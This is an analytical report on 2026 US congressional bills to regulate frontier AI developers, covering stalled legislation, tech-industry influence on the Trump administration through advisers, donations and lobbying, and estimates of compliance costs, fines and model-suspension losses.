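Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on July 21 as part of a package that also covered data centers and worker retraining. AI was already a defining issue of Warner's re-election campaign in Virginia, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

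The bill would make Trump's voluntary review compulsory. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would have to give the NSA their most capable models at least 21 days before release, along with the weights and the software needed to run them. A board based at NIST would design the tests that determine which models are covered. The NSA would give advice but could not stop a release or order changes, and the developer could release the model even if the tests were unfinished.

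A developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed on the market. At that minimum, a full year would cost $36.5 million, which a company with tens of billions in revenue could treat as a fee. Sen. Mark Warner's bill is milder than the FRONTIER Act on incident reporting. His office's summary, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), describes a voluntary system modeled on the one for aviation.

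Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had opposed Trump's preemption plans, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a tougher bill in 2025. Developers would have to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. The bill also uses the 10^26 threshold, and its fines start at $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

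Other senators took the opposite approach. Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would set up the kind of regulatory sandbox for AI products that the White House recommended in March. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* promised that it would cut "bureaucratic red tape". Marsha Blackburn's draft would override state laws that conflict with its own provisions. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, also supported a uniform federal standard, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Young had a separate bill to put CAISI into law, which Obernolte and Trahan had included in their June draft. Trump's complaint could apply to Hawley's or Warner's bill, but it does not describe Cruz's.

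### Why none had moved by August 7

The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act were two weeks old when the interview came out, and the House normally leaves for its summer recess in late July. That timing mostly explains why the two House bills hadn't advanced, but not why Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was still waiting after most of a year.

AI measures could advance if they were narrow enough. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists three technology bills that cleared House committees in July, none of them about frontier developers. The House also voted 216 to 212 to pass its annual defense bill, which includes a program for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon. That program would apply to the military, not to the companies Trump was talking about.

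The FRONTIER Act had to get through committee first. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to BillTrack50's *US HR9925* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan both sat on Energy and Commerce, but neither had a leadership post there, so they could not schedule a markup. That was up to the chair, Brett Guthrie, who had promised in 2025 to keep working on preemption.

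Preemption was also the hardest thing to agree on. The House Democratic Commission on AI, which Lieu co-chairs, opposed the June draft within hours of its release. Mollenkamp, a CQ Roll Call reporter, noted that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the plan to override state laws. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Johnson's majority was so small that he would need Democratic votes if even a few members like Roy opposed the bill. But the White House and many in the industry wanted preemption, so dropping it would have lost the bill support elsewhere.

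The sponsors tried to solve this in July by proposing to override fewer kinds of state law. On July 21, Senator Cruz said he intended to hold a markup of a different bill, a children's privacy bill from Blackburn, if she introduced it with narrow preemption of state AI laws. NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association, warned that the work could be delayed into September and that the House and Senate versions would be hard to reconcile.

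Republican leaders had shown more interest in preempting state laws than in creating new duties for developers. In 2025, Steve Scalise tried to put preemption into the defense bill without an accompanying federal safety law. He, Johnson and Thune did not sponsor any of the frontier bills, though leaders seldom sponsor such bills. Meanwhile, the White House was working on its voluntary framework and considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Lau and colleagues. Republican leaders could reasonably wait for the results before spending time on a bill that split the party.

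The November 3 election made it easier for Congress to put off the bills. Every House seat and about a third of Senate seats were on the ballot, and members would spend much of the autumn campaigning. Democrats who expected to win the House had less reason to give up the state laws in a compromise that year. King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. Supporters of the House bills wanted to move faster. "We need to get this bill across the finish line this year," Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC on August 6, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Punchbowl News published Trump's interview the next day.

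## August 2026: criticism of the administration's ties to the tech industry

On August 6, the day before Punchbowl News published its interview with Trump, Reuters reported that critics thought he was going easy on AI companies because he was close to them. *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans and Democrats* (Rozen and Alper, 2026) quoted two Democrats and two Trump supporters, all unhappy with his response to the July incidents. He had said he was "looking at controls", but two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure there were no new rules.

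### Why a Trump ally and a Democrat agreed

Steve Bannon, a conservative broadcaster and Trump's former chief strategist, blamed "too cozy a relationship between the companies and the staff" in the White House and the national security agencies. He said he normally opposed the "administrative state", but that AI needed "at least a rudimentary framework" of regulation. In December 2025 he had told NPR that a nail salon opening on Capitol Hill faced ten times as much regulation as AI. He also wanted AI companies to pause their pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the risks were better understood.

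Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said Trump was "AWOL" because he thought the billionaires who owned the AI companies were on his side. Wyden accused Trump and his Republican allies of working to block state AI laws and "knocking down the basic protections" that companies like Anthropic had put on their models. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Wyden wanted Trump to deal with the security problems and leave the existing protections alone, but he did not propose a specific rule to Reuters.

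Bannon and Wyden agreed because neither trusted the companies to influence their own regulation. But Bannon blamed Trump's staff, which let him criticize the policy without turning on Trump. Wyden blamed Trump himself, three months before an election in which Democrats hoped to win back Congress.

Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who had called for mandatory testing in July, wrote on X that Trump "took millions from AI billionaires" and was "asleep at the wheel". He complained that no one had seen the voluntary review. No one outside the government and the invited companies had seen it. Amy Kremer, a right-wing organizer who helped arrange the rally before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, said the industry had built "a moat around the White House".

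Four people are weak evidence for the headline's claim about "MAGA Republicans and Democrats", and Rozen and Alper wrote of "a handful of voices". But Republican governors and attorneys general had already fought Trump's plans to override state AI laws, so Bannon and Kremer were not alone on the right.

Calling Trump's officials "AWOL" was unfair. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (September 2026), senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to discuss possible guardrails. By August 6, though, they had finished only a voluntary framework, which they had begun before the incidents and wouldn't publish.

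The White House did not answer Reuters' request for comment. It did reply to similar criticism in September, when spokesman Kush Desai told Axios that Trump had "always listened to a variety of opinions". *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) also quoted him as saying that Trump, unlike Biden, kept an "open line of communication with tech leaders instead of castigating them". Desai called this a major reason why America's technological lead had grown, but offered no evidence for that claim. He accepted that tech leaders had unusual access to Trump and defended it as good policy.

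### Officials and advisers from the industry

Trump had brought several tech investors and executives into his administration. Elon Musk oversaw cuts to the federal workforce in early 2025. Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. As of early June 2026, he was about to leave, according to Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

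David Sacks attracted the most criticism. Trump chose him as AI and crypto czar in December 2024 and made him a special government employee, a temporary status that allows up to 130 days of work in any 12 months. He remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. Federal law generally makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own investments, so the White House gave Sacks waivers. In September, Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter asking him how many days he had worked, because he was "deeply invested" in companies his decisions could affect.

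Sacks sold some of his holdings. In June 2025, Axios (2025) reported on a White House memo showing he was getting rid of investments such as xAI and Meta. But in December 2025, he and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in tech companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The New York Times counted at least 449, a figure the advocacy group Public Citizen repeated in *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*. The Times concluded that Sacks had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role, which he denied (Fortune, 2025).

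Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Sacks replied on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, that he had sold investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him money. He said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

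The count of more than 400 makes Sacks's stake in the frontier bills look larger than it probably was. By late 2025 many software companies had "ties to AI", and most of them would never train a model large enough for the FRONTIER Act to cover. They had more to gain from Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, which Sacks helped shape.

Sacks left the czar's job on March 26, 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had ended. Bose reported for Reuters that Sacks would keep promoting Trump's March framework. Sacks also became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations but cannot issue rules. He called Trump before the canceled signing in May, two months after leaving the White House post. Basu described him as a "powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president".

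The other 13 members of the council were mostly from the tech industry. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) listed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen, among others. Nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic was on the list. Fortune (2026) noted that Trump had left off both Musk and Sam Altman, so being a large donor or prominent executive did not guarantee a seat.

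### Donations to Trump's committees and midterm groups

Tech companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., Rozen and Alper reported. MAGA Inc. is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Musk apparently accounts for most of the total, since he spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election. He also makes cars and rockets, so his spending can't all be attributed to AI policy.

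The donations to MAGA Inc. after Trump's return to office are more closely connected to AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $12 million after the January 2025 inauguration. Musk, Google investor Asha Jadeja, and Stephen Schwarzman, whose firm Blackstone invests in AI infrastructure, gave at least $5 million each in 2025. Together these donors gave at least $52 million. Trump could not run for president again, but the committee could spend the money on candidates he favored.

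AI companies and investors also put money into the 2026 midterm elections. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), they gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants tighter campaign finance laws, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz among the donors. Tech Oversight, a group critical of the industry, put tech companies' contributions to midterm super PACs at more than $190 million. The two totals probably overlap.

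Much of this spending targeted offices below the presidency. Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Basu reported that Sacks had given his blessing to another midterm operation, which had more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules.

Campaign Legal Center believes the industry's early spending on Trump produced "clear 'returns'" in influence over policy, and that the industry then turned to Congress for more. Tech Oversight wrote that the industry was trying to "buy the referees". The donations are documented, but the claim that they bought influence is an inference. The midterm total also includes money from Anthropic, which wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe models.

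### What the companies spent on lobbying

AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) found that 11 tech companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying between January and June 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Six of the companies together employed 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

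The table shows those six companies' spending in millions of dollars. The first-quarter figures come from Tech Oversight and the second-quarter ones from Issue One.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in those six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the second quarter, its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Meta's worked on child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy, and OpenAI's worked on issues including copyright and cloud computing. Lobbying totals don't show which side a company was on, and much of this money had nothing to do with frontier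 safety rules.

Lobbying spending rose again after the July incidents. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big tech company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the table gives only about $4.4 million for the same three companies, so POGO and Issue One must have counted differently.

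Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is wrong, and POGO noted that some companies favored more oversight. He has better support for his claim that the industry was spending heavily while much of the public wanted regulation.

### Did the ties change Trump's policy?

Sacks is the clearest case of an investor with direct access to Trump helping to weaken a specific safety measure. Trump called off the May signing after hearing from him. Basu attributed the shorter review period in the June order to warnings from Sacks and industry leaders that three months was an eternity in frontier AI.

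It only partly fits Bannon's account, which blamed a cozy relationship between the companies and Trump's staff. Some officials did side with the tech executives, but Sacks went around the staff to reach Trump. Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, did not come from the tech industry. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reported that she had coordinated the departments working on AI for eight months.

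Critics can point to other decisions that companies had sought. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months for the measure against state AI laws that Trump signed in December 2025, according to NPR. Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times what it spent in 2024, and the White House dropped its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Issue One said the White House had also intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. If so, the White House did their two companies a direct favor, though it concerned social media more than frontier models.

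Later evidence also supports this criticism. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg helped shape a late-September pact between the White House and AI companies, which he began thinking about at a state dinner the week before. Few people outside the industry have that kind of opportunity to suggest policy to a president.

But Trump also did things that a president protecting the industry would probably have avoided. He signed the June order, which *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described as a sharp change of direction. His Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off its newest models. Later that month OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request, although its president and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc. the year before. White House staff also drafted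 an order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft is therefore evidence only that some officials wanted to do more.

The action against Anthropic is evidence against the claim that Trump went easy on AI companies in general. It is weaker evidence against Wyden's version, in which Trump favored companies he saw as friendly, because Anthropic had quarreled with the Pentagon and received the harshest treatment of any developer. However, officials also had security concerns, and they lifted the restrictions within weeks. Favoritism is possible, but Anthropic's treatment alone does not establish it.

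The companies also wanted different things, so almost any decision would have pleased some of them. Anthropic and OpenAI favored the voluntary reviews that Sacks helped delay. Anthropic wanted binding rules, while Andreessen wanted federal legislation mainly to end the patchwork of state laws, which he called a "startup killer". When Trump called off the May signing, he sided with one part of the industry against another.

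A simpler explanation is that Trump already disliked regulation and the donors gave him money because they agreed with him. He revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, before the Brockmans gave their $25 million, so their gift can't have caused his general approach. The tech money he received in 2024 could have, and later donations could have made him less willing to change his mind after the July incidents.

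The record shows that Sacks and a few executives could reach Trump directly, and in May this access probably delayed and weakened an order. No document or witness links a donation to a decision, and there is no evidence that anyone from the industry asked Trump to hold back after the July incidents. He had also been skeptical of AI rules long before then, so his August remark about Congress can be explained without donor influence.

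### The split among Trump's supporters

The argument between Bannon and Sacks had divided Trump's supporters since at least December 2025. Around the time Trump signed the order against state AI laws, Bannon went to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, to lobby against Sacks's policies. He told NPR that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgment, not Sacks's conflicts of interest. In his view, Sacks cared only about the tech industry's growing power and not about public safety.

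Sacks had the support of investors and executives who thought that rules would slow American companies and help China. Their allies among Republican leaders in Congress included Ted Cruz and Steve Scalise. Sacks wanted a federal law mainly to replace the states' rules with a single standard. In September 2026 he suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned about AI's dangers was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

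Bannon's side was less united. Josh Hawley wanted the government to test models before their release, Marsha Blackburn was most concerned with protecting children, and Ron DeSantis objected to the federal government overriding Florida's laws. All three distrusted large tech companies, but a bill that satisfied one of them could lose another's support. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would give Hawley some of the federal oversight he wanted but take away powers that DeSantis wanted to keep.

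Bannon also feared that taxpayers would have to rescue AI companies if the investment boom collapsed. Sacks had been one of the loudest supporters of rescuing Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when the government backed $175 billion in deposits. He wrote in November 2025 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", but weeks later he warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Reuters reported that by June 2026 Trump was considering having the government buy stakes in AI companies. Such stakes would give the government its own financial interest in keeping regulation light.

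Trump's closest tech allies were better placed than Bannon to win this argument because they could call Trump directly and had money to spend on the midterms. A Republican in Congress who supported stricter AI rules risked opposition from both the $100 million operation that Sacks had endorsed and a president who had just accused Congress of trying to put the industry out of business.

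## Would the bills put AI companies out of business?

The three words Reuters quoted do not explain how Congress would ruin the AI industry. Others had made arguments that could support Trump's claim, but most said only that rules would slow American developers or favor some companies over others. Many were also discussing state laws or Trump's own policies, so their arguments apply to the bills only by extension.

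### The strongest case for Trump's claim

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to stop selling a model, which is the most direct way a bill could put a developer out of business. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis company RANE, argued that the administration's own limits on releasing and exporting frontier models threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. A statutory power to suspend sales raises the same worry. OpenAI, which had just limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, did not want such vetting to become "the long-term default".

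Delay could hurt a company that never received such an order. A frontier model earns the most while it is better than its rivals, which may be only for a few months. Sacks and industry leaders made this argument in the spring against a 90-day review. It applies best to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would bar developers from selling a model until they had submitted it for testing. The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period, and a developer could publish the required report on the day it released the model.

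Companies' duties under different laws also add up. In November, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for large tech companies, was still arguing for a single rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that New York, California and the European Union's code of practice set different deadlines for reporting incidents, so a company could have to report one serious incident several times on different schedules. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem in the United States by overriding the state frontier laws, but a company selling in Europe would still have to follow Europe's rules.

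Investors and free-market think tanks worry most about small companies, as Marc Andreessen did when he complained about the patchwork of state laws. In 2024, his firm and Meta opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, partly because developers of open-weight models cannot control how other people use those models.

Rules can also become stricter after Congress enacts them. Sacks worried in May that voluntary reviews would become mandatory. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce official would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could tighten them without another vote in Congress. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this rulemaking power as "narrow", but the bill's standard of acceptable risk is loose enough to allow strict requirements. But the official could not lower the size thresholds to cover smaller companies.

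### What compliance would cost

The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost to private companies after a committee approves it, and no committee had approved the FRONTIER Act by August. The closest estimates are for other laws, and several come from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. Rinehart thinks supporters of AI safety laws play down the costs.

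In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) looked at a rule proposed by Biden's Commerce Department that would require developers of very large models to report to it every quarter. The department estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. CCIA and two other business groups said this was far too low. Rinehart asked three AI models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. He used a similar method in AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic* and in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025).

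| Rule | Estimated cost to one company | Who or what made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reporting rule | 333 hours a year | Commerce Department |
| Commerce reporting rule | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year | Three AI models |
| Commerce reporting rule | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | The head of a cryptocurrency payments company |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | AI models |
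| California's AB 1018, a much broader bill on automated decisions | $2 million to $6 million over ten years | Four AI models |

These estimates are weak. An AI model playing a compliance officer has no access to a real company's records, and for the Commerce rule the highest answer was four times the lowest. Rinehart wrote that the models "consistently" predicted higher costs than officials did, but one of the three gave a lower figure than the Commerce Department. He admitted that all the estimates were "heroic". Official estimates are not much more reliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 of them, which found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

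Evidence from Europe is even more limited. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its planned AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system, such as hiring software, plus several thousand euros for checks. That estimate came before the EU added duties for general-purpose models, so it is of little use for judging the costs to frontier developers.

Still, the costs would have to be enormously higher than estimated to threaten a leading company. A California government study used by Rinehart put lawyers' wages at about $101 an hour. At that rate, the highest estimate for New York's law comes to about $283,000. At $1,000 an hour, it would be $2.8 million, less than a hundredth of 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year). That revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report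 that Fortune summarized.

The FRONTIER Act would cost more than New York's law because it requires outside audits, and nobody knows what those would cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are "no standardised external audits" of whether developers follow their safety frameworks. If OpenAI had to spend $100 million a year on auditors and verifiers, enough to pay 200 experts $500,000 each, that would be 0.2% of its revenue.

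AI companies already have to do some of this work. California requires them to publish safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that companies can show they comply with EU law by signing a code that calls for such frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 unless a federal law overrides the state's. The FRONTIER Act would therefore add only the cost of what it requires beyond companies' existing duties.

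NetChoice, a tech trade group, objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime", and its policy director, Patrick Hedger, said the draft put trade secrets at risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could make the yearly auditors read documents on site and stop them from taking notes. The largest companies would find it harder to restrict their licensed verifiers, who would have access to records, staff and systems. A leak from a verifier could hurt a developer more than the verifier's fee.

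### What the fines would come to

The maximum fine for an ordinary violation of the FRONTIER Act is $1 million a day. A company that left one violation uncorrected for a year could owe $365 million, or about 0.7% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. The maximum is the same for smaller companies, so the fine could be a much larger share of their revenue.

| Company and conduct | Maximum fine for a full year | Share of annual revenue |
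|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, one violation | $365 million | 0.7% |
| OpenAI, ten violations at once | $3.65 billion | 7.3% |
| OpenAI, defying a suspension order under the FRONTIER Act | $3.65 billion | 7.3% |
| OpenAI, defying a shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act | $7.3 billion | 14.6% |
| Developer with $500 million in revenue, one violation | $365 million | 73% |
| Developer barely in the "large" tier, one violation | $365 million | About 22 times its revenue |

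The last company would have taken in just over $50 million in three years, or about $17 million a year, so 17 days of the maximum fine would cost it about a year's revenue. It would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time, so it would have wealthy investors, but they might not want to pay a fine larger than its yearly spending on AI. Start-ups below the "large" tier have fewer duties but face the same maximum fine for failing to report an incident or publish a report on a new model.

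Courts could impose these maximum fines only if a company ignored a violation for a year. The company could avoid most of the fine by correcting the violation sooner. The EU can already fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For OpenAI, that would be about $1.5 billion, four times the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single yearlong violation.

A company could get stuck in violation through no fault of its own if it couldn't find a competent auditor. The bill's sponsors guarded against this for the largest developers, whose time limit for hiring a licensed verifier starts only after Commerce has licensed one that can take on the work. They included no similar protection for the yearly audit that every large developer would need. A small developer at the end of a long queue for auditors would have to rely on a court to be lenient.

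OpenAI was losing money without these fines. The Next Web reported in November that the company had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A $1 million daily fine would add less than 1% to that loss, which works out to about $118 million a day. But a company that loses this much depends on investors to keep paying its bills. A public finding that it had broken a safety law might scare them more than the fine would, though that effect can't be calculated.

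### What a suspension would cost

The power to suspend a model is the only part of the FRONTIER Act that could plausibly close a leading company. OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $137 million a day. If a provisional order stopped all of it for the maximum 45 days, the company would lose about $6.2 billion. A 90-day final order after that would raise the loss to $18.5 billion, or 37% of a year's revenue, and any renewal would add to it.

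A real suspension would probably cost far less, because an order would name particular models and customers could use older ones. OpenAI would lose about $4.6 billion if a quarter of its revenue stopped for 135 days. But according to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the order would normally also cover any model the developer later trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A lab that uses its best model to generate training data for the next one could therefore have both suspended.

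Obeying such an order could cost a company much more than the $10 million daily fine for defying it, so a company that considered only the money might keep selling. The threat of prison and a court injunction would do more than the fine to make it comply.

The closest real case is Anthropic, which switched off two models because of the June export restrictions and was able to offer them again after 18 days. It kept selling other models, so Kitson (2026), relying on CNBC, was wrong to write in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that the restrictions forced the company to "halt its activities for two weeks". Anthropic survived, but an order lasting four or five months would be much harder to withstand.

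The Secretary could suspend a model only over an imminent catastrophic risk. A careful Secretary might never use this power, but a careless or hostile one could do a lot of damage before a court reviewed the facts, and Trump's supporters might reasonably fear how a later Democratic administration would use it. This is the best argument for Trump's claim, though it only supports changing the section of one bill that grants the power.

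### Small companies and open models

A start-up would need a large training budget to be covered. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on California's law posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites experts who estimate that a training run at the 10^26 threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) concluded that neither California's nor New York's law applies to small developers, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold.

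As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold could cover more companies each year unless Commerce raised it. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, has warned that thresholds based on computing could label harmless systems as risky and miss small models that are dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. Both errors are possible. A harmless start-up covered by mistake would have to file a few reports, which would be a nuisance but would be unlikely to put it out of business.

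The FRONTIER Act does not ban open-weight models or exempt them. A company that released the weights of an existing frontier model would have to publish a new report. A suspension order would do little to stop people using copies they had already downloaded, so it might hurt the developer less than it would hurt a closed rival. But since nobody can recall the weights, a verifier might be slower to accept that an open release's benefits outweighed its risks. Verifiers would have reason to be cautious, because Commerce would have to revoke their licenses if models they had approved turned out to be too dangerous. This could discourage large companies from releasing the weights of their best models.

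### Who supported and opposed the FRONTIER Act

Less than a week after the bill's introduction, Trahan's office published a press release of endorsements, *What They’re Saying*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode AI and Secure AI Now, which campaign for AI safety rules, also praised it, as did the Foundation for American Innovation. Samuel Hammond, the foundation's AI policy director, liked that the bill focused on a few leading companies and left the rest of the industry alone.

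Many of these supporters wanted changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on outside audits, said Congress should not override state laws until their federal replacements were ready. Bullock thought passing such a bill would still be a "heavy lift". Andrew Freedman of Fathom praised the bill because it would create a competitive market of verifiers that could adapt faster than fixed rules.

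A sponsor's press release includes only friendly comments, and this one had none from an AI developer or industry trade group. Not all the companies were hostile to such rules, since Anthropic and OpenAI had declined to join the lobbying against Illinois's audit law, but that does not mean they endorsed a federal bill.

Much of the public opposition came earlier, in response to the June draft, and a good part of it was from people who thought the draft was too lenient on the companies. The Washington Examiner quoted two union leaders, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants, who called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry". Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce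 them. NetChoice was the main industry critic in the Examiner article. The sponsors later narrowed the part that overrides state laws, which may have won over some critics on the left.

These complaints are hard to reconcile with a bill that would destroy the industry. The unions may have underestimated the duties in the draft, and they cared mostly about state laws. But if the audits and fines were ruinous, many more companies would probably have said so.

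In October 2025 Sacks gave a different explanation for why some companies want regulation. He accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear of AI to get rules that would hold back its competitors. Rules can hold back smaller companies because compliance takes a larger share of their revenue. If compliance cost $2 million a year, a developer with $17 million in revenue would spend 12% of it on compliance, while the cost to OpenAI would be negligible. Large labs also have safety teams and lawyers who already do some of the work.

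The FRONTIER Act is a poor tool for this purpose, though. Its most expensive requirement, using a licensed verifier, applies only to the very largest developers, so the leading labs would have to let outsiders into their systems while smaller rivals would be exempt. The charge is more plausible when it comes to the bill's effect on mid-tier companies, which would need a yearly audit but have little revenue to pay for it. A company can also sincerely believe in a rule that helps it, so showing that Anthropic would benefit does not show that the rule is bad.

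### The argument that rules would help China

Most opponents of AI rules can argue that even a modest delay would be dangerous, so they do not need to show that a company would go bankrupt. Trump gave this reason for calling off the signing in May. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, described AI in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) as a race against China that depends on "smart policy, not government control". His committee is one of the two that received the FRONTIER Act. A December 2025 opinion piece for Fox News said America must not "regulate itself into second place", but added that speed alone would not be enough.

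The argument has three premises: rules slow developers down, slower developers lose their lead to China, and losing that lead would be worse than the dangers the rules are supposed to prevent.

**Some rules slow developers down.** A company that has to wait for permission loses time, as OpenAI did in June when it limited a release. Audits and incident reports take up staff time, but the FRONTIER Act would let a developer keep training and selling models while doing this work. The act's suspension power could cause a long delay, and so could the Hawley–Blumenthal bill if testing were slow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later proposed a deliberate wait of 60 to 90 days in some cases. The China argument is much stronger against some of these measures than others.

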